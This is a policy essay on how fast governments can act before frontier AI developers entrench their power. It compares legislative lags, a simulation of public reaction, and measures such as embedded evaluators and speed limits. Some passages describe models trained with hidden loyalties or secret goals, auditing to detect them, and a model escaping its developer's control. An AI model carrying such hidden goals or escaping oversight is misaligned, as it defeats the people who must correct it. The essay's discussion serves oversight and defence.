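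The fairest comparison between open-weight and closed models uses private tests on the day the open-weight model comes out. If the next few leading open-weight models were less than two months behind on such tests, closed models' lead would clearly be shrinking. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and forecasts that open models will catch up around August 2027 if both rates continue. Dborin's trend line is a reason not to rely on that forecast.

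Leads would be growing if open-weight models began to arrive more than ten months behind the leading models, longer than almost any lag measured recently, or if one company stayed first on the Epoch Capabilities Index for over a year. Six months in first place would not be unusual, since OpenAI has already held it that long twice.

Developers could make their lead easier to measure by publishing the date when their staff first used each model. If the wait between that date and public release grew from a few months to a year, the true lead could be growing even while the lag between public releases stayed the same. Another bad sign for competition would be Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek no longer publishing the weights of its best model.

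Price changes could be evidence of leverage that capability tests don't measure. If a developer raised its prices after a rival matched its models and most customers stayed, the likely reason would be switching costs. In that case, better models from rivals might not be enough to reduce the developer's power.

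## How long governments take to act

If rivals can't reduce a developer's leverage, governments have to do it, and they rarely act within a few months. Their delay, the policy lag L, has five stages:

L = recognition + drafting + enactment + entry into force + first enforcement

The stages add up, so a quick vote in the legislature saves little time if companies then get two years to prepare. Recognition is the hardest stage to put a date on, because officials usually notice a problem gradually. The durations below therefore start from the first formal step, such as a public consultation or an investigation, and somewhat understate the full lag.

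### Two European laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has been through all five stages. The European Commission opened a consultation in July 2009 and proposed a law in January 2012. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text. Parliament settled its position in March 2014 and the Council settled its own in June 2015, according to IAPP's *Key dates for EU initiatives*. They reached a provisional agreement six months later. The official record, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2012/0011/COD COM (2012) 11*, dates the signature to April 27, 2016.

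Organizations had two more years to prepare before the GDPR applied in May 2018. In January 2019, nine and a half years after the consultation opened, the French regulator fined Google €50 million, the first large GDPR penalty for a technology company. Many companies were still looking for ways around the law. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, wrote in its report on 2018 that they seemed to treat it "more as a legal puzzle".

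The EU's AI Act has moved faster so far, but some of its rules are still years away. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020 and a proposal in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act became law in June 2024. Its first prohibitions applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the companies providing those models for another year.

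A lack of technical standards delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026. The EU postponed some of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and others from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, also attributes the delay to slow preparation by national authorities.

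Enacting the postponement took just over eight months. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied (law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The EU can evidently amend the Act quickly, at least when the change gives companies more time, though the think tank Centre for Future Generations had expected amending it to be difficult (*The closing window for AI governance*).

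### American states and courts

California took less than two years to regulate frontier developers, even though its first attempt failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

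Antitrust cases rely on existing law, but they still take years in court. The US government sued Standard Oil in November 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld the breakup in May 1911. The government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in November 1974, the trial began more than six years later, and the company split up on January 1, 1984, under a settlement. In the Google search case, the government sued in October 2020, and the court ordered remedies in September 2025.

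| Case | Preparation | Enactment or trial | Taking effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 30 | 51 | 25 | 106 |
| EU AI Act, first rules | 14 | 38 | 8 | 60 |
| EU AI Act, all rules | 14 | 38 | 50 | 101 |
| California's SB 53 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | – | 9 | 12 | 22 |
| Standard Oil | 21 | 54 | 7 | 82 |
| AT&T | 12 | 93 | 16 | 121 |
| Google Search | 15 | 45 | 13 | 73 |

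The months are rounded, so totals can differ from the sums by one. Preparation runs from the first consultation, investigation or failed bill to the formal proposal or lawsuit. For the court cases, "taking effect" runs from the judgment, or from the court's approval of the AT&T settlement, to the breakup or the order on remedies.

The table makes governments look faster than they are because it leaves out efforts that came to nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, began investigating Google's search business in 2011 and dropped the investigation in January 2013. The remedy in the later lawsuit came more than 14 years after that first investigation began. By then the market had changed so much that the judge had to consider competition from AI chatbots, which hardly anyone used when the government sued. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and both sides appealed.

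### Laws passed within weeks

Congress can act much faster in an emergency. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He signed the $700 billion bank rescue on October 3, 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. President Trump signed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, on March 27, 2020, two weeks after he declared a national emergency.

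In each case the harm was sudden and undeniable. The Dow Jones index fell 778 points the day the House rejected the first version of the bank rescue, and the House passed a revised version four days later. The president and the leaders of both parties wanted a law each time. Officials could also draw on earlier proposals and plans. The Justice Department had sought some of the Patriot Act's powers for years, and Treasury staff had written a bank rescue plan called "Break the Glass" in April 2008. Existing agencies could carry out the laws immediately, so the Treasury was buying shares in the largest banks less than four weeks after the rescue became law.

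These laws mostly gave out money or gave the government more power, and few large companies objected. A law against an industry's interests is harder to pass, though a crisis can help with that too. In 1999, banks helped defeat rules on checking customers' identities, but two years later the Patriot Act imposed such checks. The emergency sped up the passage of the law far more than the steps that followed. Regulators still had to write the detailed rules, and banks did not have to comply until October 2003, almost two years after Bush signed the law.

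AI shares some of these conditions. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, so drafts are available (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Most voters want new rules, according to a Reuters poll. But the president opposes mandatory rules, and under his June 2026 executive order, federal agencies review new frontier models only if the developer volunteers.

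AI also lacks an event that everyone interprets the same way. In November 2026, a series of disruptions affected Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that they increased concern about AI but that the administration insisted they were unconnected. A developer's growing leverage would be even harder to see than a computer failure, so Congress is more likely to pass an emergency law after an AI accident or attack, and that law might do little to limit the companies' power.

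### Washington until 2029

Congress passed no major AI law in its last regular weeks before the November 2026 elections. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the September recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But the House left early and did not plan to return until after the elections, as McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went home early*.

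Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to use unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, to pass a bill requiring companies to have an AI "kill switch". He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that Congress certainly could not pass an AI bill before the elections, and probably could not in the "lame duck" weeks between the elections and the new Congress either. When the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, every bill it has not passed will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

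Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, developers' liability and the electricity costs of data centers, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Trump promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

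Experts disagree about whether Democrats could win Republican support for AI oversight. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen of Columbia University said that the administration would veto anything Congress passed and that a bipartisan approach was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate. Cohen's view fits Trump's record better, but a serious incident could quickly change Republican votes.

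Democrats could also add AI rules to the defense bill, which has to pass every year and usually becomes law in December. That makes the end of 2027 a realistic date, but the bill still needs support from both parties. In late 2025, Republican leaders tried to use it to block state AI laws and had to give up.

Congressional committees can act sooner because they don't need the president's signature. From January they can demand internal documents and make executives testify under oath. This would shorten the recognition stage even if no law followed, and would give Congress better material for an emergency bill.

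If Trump vetoes every AI bill, the next chance to enact one comes when a new president takes office on January 20, 2029. The new president might not want a law either. A law signed that summer with a year for companies to prepare would apply in mid-2030, about when an attempted coup would come in Davidson's fast case.

### What preemption would remove

The states in the table acted several times as fast as the EU or the federal courts. Congress could block them through preemption, by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

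The Trump administration has tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could implicitly override parts of some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

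Pressure can lead a state to weaken a law before a court rules on it. In 2024, Colorado took only a few months to pass a broad AI law, but it later delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026. The Justice Department and xAI sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits, the state replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices to consumers, so the original never took effect.

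A federal statute would hold up better in court than an executive order. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed such a ban in mid-2027, states could not regulate development again until mid-2030. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would put a federal ceiling on what states could do, and called states a "backstop" for when Congress stalls.

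Preemption need not delay regulation if Congress replaces the state rules with equally strong ones that start at once. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could do the job better, and the draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Developers would also have one law to follow instead of up to fifty. But if the federal rules turned out to be too weak, only Congress could fix them, and a veto or a full calendar could delay the fix for years.

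Trahan has since proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard. As Broadband Breakfast describes the plan, federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. States could still act quickly, but developers could sue over whether a particular law is more protective. States might then have to wait for the courts, which take longer than their legislatures.

### A model of the public's reaction

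A simulation posted on LessWrong tries to calculate when governments will run out of time. It combines the growing power of AI companies with public awareness, policy and elite capture, which here means the companies' ability to weaken the laws meant to control them. The companies' share of power grows with their capability lead, the value of the labor their AI replaces and their market share. In simplified form, the reaction has three equations:

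A(t) = S(U(t − 1.5))

P(t) = e × A(t − 2.5)

N(t) = P(t) × (1 − C(t))

Public awareness, A, follows visible unemployment, U, along an S-shaped curve, S, after a delay of 1.5 years. Awareness leads to policy, P, after another 2.5 years, and e measures how well the policy works. Companies remove a share, C, of the policy's effect. This share rises with their power up to a ceiling, and N is the effect that remains.

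In the baseline results, the time to intervene runs out around 2027. The companies reach a 60 percent share of power, which counts as a crisis in the simulation, in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how quickly AI replaces workers. In all three cases, N is below 8 percent at that point. The simulation's creator estimates a 55 to 65 percent chance of a stable autocracy or something equivalent within 20 years.

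The low value of N comes mostly from the assumption about capture. If policy reaches 80 percent of full strength and companies remove 90 percent of its effect, N is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent. Removing both delays could raise N to at most 10 percent, because companies would still remove 90 percent of the policy's effect. If they removed only half of it, N would be 40 percent with the delays unchanged.

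Growth in lobbying spending is the main evidence for such strong capture, but it poorly measures what companies get for their money. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose about sevenfold from 2023 to 2024, but from a very small base, and it less than doubled the next year. The AI industry also lost the 2025 Senate vote on banning state regulation. The simulation's creator says capture could make the reaction negative, but the formula doesn't allow this unless C exceeds 1.

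The delays better explain why the time to act runs out in 2027, which is the date of the earliest crisis minus their four-year total. The same subtraction gives 2034 and 2037 for the slower scenarios, so the 2027 warning depends on the fastest forecast of job losses. The policy delay of 2.5 years may be too short, since the examples cited are four years for the GDPR and six for America's first antitrust law. The awareness delay looks too long, because voters' worries about electricity prices and the behavior of AI agents made AI an important issue in the 2026 elections without mass unemployment.

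The simulation's creator concedes that its dates could be wrong by three to five years, which is longer than the time left until 2027. The simulation also models rival companies as one group and leaves out electricity shortages. We can't use it to set a deadline, but it shows that capture could defeat even a policy that arrived on time.

### Fast, typical and slow

The recorded durations allow a rougher comparison with E, the time until developers can defeat a measure. A fast lag might be six months, for an emergency law that an existing agency can enforce. A typical lag might be four years, about the time between the AI Act's proposal and its first prohibitions. A slow lag might be nine years, as with the GDPR or AT&T. Developers could become entrenched after one year if automated research gave one of them an enormous lead, or after ten if customers slowly came to depend on them.

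| Policy lag | Entrenchment after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (6 months) | In time, by 6 months | In time, by 2½ years | In time, by 9½ years |
| Typical (4 years) | 3 years late | 1 year late | In time, by 6 years |
| Slow (9 years) | 8 years late | 6 years late | In time, by 1 year |

If AI developers could entrench their power within a year, only an emergency law would arrive in time, and passing one would require an obvious crisis. Secret progress inside a company might not cause such a crisis until it was too late. If entrenchment took ten years, even the slow process would finish with a year to spare, but a single lost lawsuit or postponed deadline could use up that year.

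Whether a state or Congress legislates matters most if entrenchment takes about three years. A state law that moved as fast as California's SB 53 would take effect after 23 months, leaving 13 months to enforce it. If Congress preempted the states and the president vetoed federal rules until 2029, neither the states nor Congress could put a new rule into force in time.

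## Which measures can take effect in time

If developers could entrench their power in about three years, governments can't wait for an ideal law and will have to rely partly on weaker measures that start sooner. We can sort the options by how long after December 2026 each would first change what a developer does. But developers can ignore some of the quickest measures, and others would give more power to the largest companies or to a president.

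### Within months, without new statutes

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They could see a new model months before its release and learn how much research it was doing, which would show them how fast the company's lead was growing. They might also notice if someone tampered with a model's training to give it a hidden loyalty. But the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it or restrict what the evaluators publish, as it did with METR's October assessment. If evaluators can report only to the company, they do little to help a government act in time.

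Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to improve later ones. This slightly slows the feedback loop in automated AI research. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic may lengthen its own over time. Suppose a developer trains a better model every 120 days and makes no progress during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 percent, and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. If automated research cut the cycle to 30 days, even 14 days would lengthen it by almost half. These are upper limits, because human researchers and older models keep working during the wait.

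Rivals don't have to wait, so the promise should slightly shrink Anthropic's lead, as should its decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Both choices reduce the company's leverage, but they also give it a reason to change its mind if a rival overtakes it.

The White House accord covers more companies. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have. They should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor to check the monitoring again. A committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company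 fixes any problems.

The board committee could be the most useful safeguard against a coup from inside a company, because directors would hear from auditors as well as from the chief executive. It would be a weaker check at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the directors.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The FTC can sue a company that misleads consumers with a false promise, but is unlikely to while the president prefers self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which would let the largest companies write standards that suit them.

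Government buyers can act almost as quickly, because they can put conditions in their next contract. Since 2025, agencies have had federal guidance to avoid getting locked in to one AI supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data and models elsewhere. Forethought's report on coups goes further, recommending that governments buy military AI from several providers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that contracts require models to follow the law and developers to check them for hidden loyalties.

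Such conditions slow both dependence and progress toward a coup, but only if the buyer wants them. The Defense Department used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions on Claude, including on surveillance of Americans. Purchasing can therefore increase a president's power while reducing a developer's.

### Laws already in force

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last duty is unusual because it gives a government some information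 about models that the public can't use.

The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, takes in that much every 11 minutes. The law also defines catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company can become much more powerful without causing anything close to that.

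The EU's AI Act has much stronger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, which for OpenAI would be about $1.5 billion.

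These powers come closer than any others in force today to restraining frontier developers. However, they apply mainly to models that companies supply in Europe, so they would do little to slow automated research on a model that a San Francisco company uses only internally. A developer with a long lead could also threaten to withhold its best model from Europe. The Commission would then have to decide whether European businesses could manage without it.

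A lawsuit could in principle stop development as well as sales. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

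A judge can issue a temporary order within weeks, but this suit is unlikely to succeed. California's main unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and judges are reluctant to halt a whole industry over harm that hasn't happened. The suit could still be useful if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents. If it succeeded, developers outside the case, including Chinese ones, could catch up with the five defendants.

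### The dispute over safety talks

If AI companies agreed to delay better models, they could violate US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and the leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI supported the general direction. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

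The subscribers will need better evidence than that, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough to bring an antitrust case without facts that suggest an agreement. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. But the lawsuit could discourage private talks about safety, since a company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

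Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks between AI companies, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call Amodei's request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington has different leaders. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

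Such guidance could come quickly. A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge them. In 2020, the department promised to answer requests about the pandemic within a week. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share information about computer security threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar statement could cover information about test methods and safety incidents.

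The best argument for a waiver is that guidance wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act already offers something in between. It lets companies make agreements under official supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust suits, as it did for medical suppliers during the pandemic. This might work for sharing safety research, but it would be a poor way to set the speed of AI progress, because the leading companies could agree on a pace that kept them ahead, and customers would have no say. If the pace needs limiting, a legislature should set the limit, and companies wouldn't need a waiver to obey it.

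### Within one to two years, by statute

Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It is a shorter bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its main requirements depend on a developer's size and include published descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). OpenAI supports the audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

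Anthropic privately showed lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model with a hidden loyalty to the chief executive might not qualify, because it would be doing what someone at the developer wanted.

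Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), critics object that the court would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one. The bill would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

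Both bills rely on outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would then have a reason to compete by offering lower prices and easier evaluations. In June, Amodei had wanted a much stricter system in which the government would authorize and inspect private evaluators, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been making since then. Hashim credits Anthropic's bill with better rules on company security and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act's.

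After what Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes as anger among safety advocates, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for legislation that are considerably tougher:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
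2. Government agencies or evaluators they license would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, training or internal deployment.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next.
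5. The law would also limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal deployment does most to slow a growing capability lead, because a developer gains that lead before it releases anything. It is also the easiest of these powers to abuse. A court has already found that the Trump administration unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, and an administration that could stop a company's research could punish it much more severely. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would probably work better than making officials win a lawsuit before they can block deployment, provided a company could appeal quickly to a court.

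### Speed limits and ceilings

A waiting period that applied to every developer would keep the companies in the same order but shrink the leader's advantage. If it made software efficiency double every three months instead of every month, a three-month lead would give the leader a twofold advantage instead of an eightfold one. Governments would also have more time to respond.

On the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). These limits could reduce a lead more than a waiting period would. If the leader had to stop at a threshold for six months, a rival three months behind would reach it in that time. But a leader that proved its safeguards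 worked before its rivals did could move ahead while they waited for approval.

Both proposals depend on measurements that nobody has agreed on. A regulator would have to decide when a model had "significantly greater capabilities" than the last one, or how far it had surpassed humans. OpenAI's favored measure, pretraining loss, does not account for reinforcement learning. A developer could avoid a waiting period by presenting a new model as a series of small updates, unless the law counted their combined effect.

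American limits wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei would address this with stricter chip export controls, a block on China's remote use of data centers, better security and a crackdown on distillation. These measures might keep American developers ahead while they slowed down. But rivals catch up partly by distilling the best models, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Holding these rivals back would leave customers with fewer alternatives and give the leading American developers more leverage.

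David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks Amodei's whole plan is "regulatory capture", meaning the industry would shape the rules to serve its own interests. He argues that big developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance and startups can't. His point about costs holds if the same rules apply to everyone. If tests and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04 percent of OpenAI's revenue but 20 percent of a startup's $100 million.

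SB 53 deals with this by applying its main duties only above a revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act does so by setting different duties for companies of different sizes. Sacks also worries about the many small custom models that businesses build, which a rule limited to frontier models would not cover. His objection is therefore a good reason for high thresholds, but a weak one for having no rules. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, which high thresholds could miss.

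### Finding out what happens inside

A law on internal deployment could be short. It might require each frontier developer to tell a regulator, in confidence, when staff first used a new model, what that model could do and how much of the company's computing power went to AI-run research. California already collects some summaries of risk, but they don't have to include any of these facts. The new reports would show whether a developer's lead was growing, without giving the regulator control over the company. Late or vague reports would defeat the law's purpose, so the regulator would need the right to inspect records.

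Employees can expose false reports if the law protects them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities about catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so it may not help a programmer who finds something suspicious in the training code. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill in May 2025. Whistleblower protection needs no technical standards and could begin as soon as a law takes effect, but it will be less useful if AI replaces most of the staff.

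Checks for hidden loyalties will take longer because the methods are still immature. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it, and that several independent groups try to make the model misbehave. It also recommends security strong enough to stop senior executives from secretly changing a model, and says models used for research should refuse to help insert a hidden loyalty.

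Auditors are probably much more likely to find a model's hidden goal if they can examine its training data. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. This was a small test with a fairly harmless goal, and an executive trying to take over a country would hide the evidence more carefully. Still, auditors would probably miss hidden goals if the law gave them access only to the finished model.

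Congress made little progress on any of these ideas in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also have given AI companies a legal duty of care, but two weeks later *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks had stalled. Senators also worked on a narrower measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure duties, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). A Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's safety bill, which he has vowed to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

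House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States are more likely to meet the two-year limit, unless Congress or the courts stop them.

### Over several years

An expert agency could update technical rules much faster than a legislature can. In June Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model for such an agency. The FAA was able to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the plane's second fatal crash, because it already had the legal power and the staff. But it had also let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. An AI agency might rely on developers in the same way, since they employ most of the people who understand the technology.

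Building the agency takes time even after a law passes. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau's first major mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. An AI agency could slow all three routes to entrenchment, but it would also concentrate authority, so whoever controlled its leaders could favor one developer over another.

Separating cloud companies from model developers would address dependence more directly. A company that rents computing power to AI developers could no longer sell a competing model or use its customers' data to imitate their products. Congress tried something similar in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. The railroads moved their coal mines into separate companies, and in 1909 the Supreme Court allowed them to carry coal from companies whose shares they owned.

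Among frontier developers, separation would affect Google most, because it runs a large cloud business and trains leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic could gain leverage if the law took an advantage away from a main competitor. They would be worse off if the law also made Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell their investments in AI developers.

Breaking up an AI developer is harder than breaking up an oil company. A court could give each successor company a copy of the same model, but it would have to divide the researchers and chips, and each successor might be too small to train the next model. A court could also order a developer to license its technology. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by letting other companies use its existing patents, mostly for free. Licensing a frontier model would help rivals immediately, but each extra copy would give thieves or terrorists another chance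 to get it. Either remedy would probably come too late if a developer could become entrenched in three years.

Public computing capacity would give researchers and small companies an alternative to the big cloud companies. SB 53 provides for a public cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it. A data center big enough to compete at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars, while the National Science Foundation's yearly budget is about $9 billion. A smaller cluster would let universities test models independently and train modest ones, but it wouldn't do much to reduce a leader's advantage. If officials kept the cluster for themselves, it would mainly strengthen the government.

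International agreements could slow a race between countries and weaken the argument that any American limit would let China win. VandeHei and Allen report that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The United States and China have taken a small first step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a broader agreement looks unlikely during this presidency, given The Star's report *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

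A treaty could also preserve the current leaders' advantage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons, while the other parties agreed not to build any. An AI treaty that let existing frontier developers continue but barred newcomers would give a few companies a similar advantage.

### The options compared

The times below are rough estimates based on past cases. The estimates for new statutes assume that a legislature acts promptly and that no president or court blocks the law.

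| Measure and who can act | First effect | Route it slows | How it could fail | Does it concentrate power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (developers) | Already begun | Lead, coup | Company limits access or publication | Little |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | Immediate | Lead | Too short, easy to drop | No |
| White House accord (signatories) | Months | Coup | No enforcement | Large companies may set the standards |
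| Purchasing conditions (agencies) | Months | Dependence, coup | Buyer wants fewer limits | Can strengthen a president |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Lead, coup | Small penalties | Little |
| AI Act (European Commission) | In force | Lead, dependence | Misses most internal use | Gives regulators power over sales |
| Suit against development (courts) | Months, if a judge agrees | Lead | Dismissal | Little |
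| Testing and power to block (legislatures) | 1 to 2 years | Lead | Veto or narrow grounds | Yes, if officials abuse it |
| 60- to 90-day wait or shared limits (legislatures) | 1 to 2 years | Lead | No agreed measure | May protect leaders from newcomers |
| Internal reports, whistleblower protection (legislatures) | 1 to 2 years | Lead, coup | Vague reports, few staff | No |
| Hidden-loyalty checks (developers, legislatures) | 1 to 2 years | Coup | Auditors lack access or skill | Little |
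| Expert agency (Congress) | 3 to 5 years | All three | Reliance on industry | Yes, in the agency |
| Cloud separation or breakup (Congress, courts) | 5 to 10 years | Dependence, lead | Evasion, long appeals | No, but can favor some rivals |
| Public computing (governments) | 2 to 5 years | Dependence | Too small | Only if officials restrict access |
| International agreement (governments) | 2 to 10 years | Lead | Refusal or cheating | Can favor existing leaders |

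### Steps that make later measures possible

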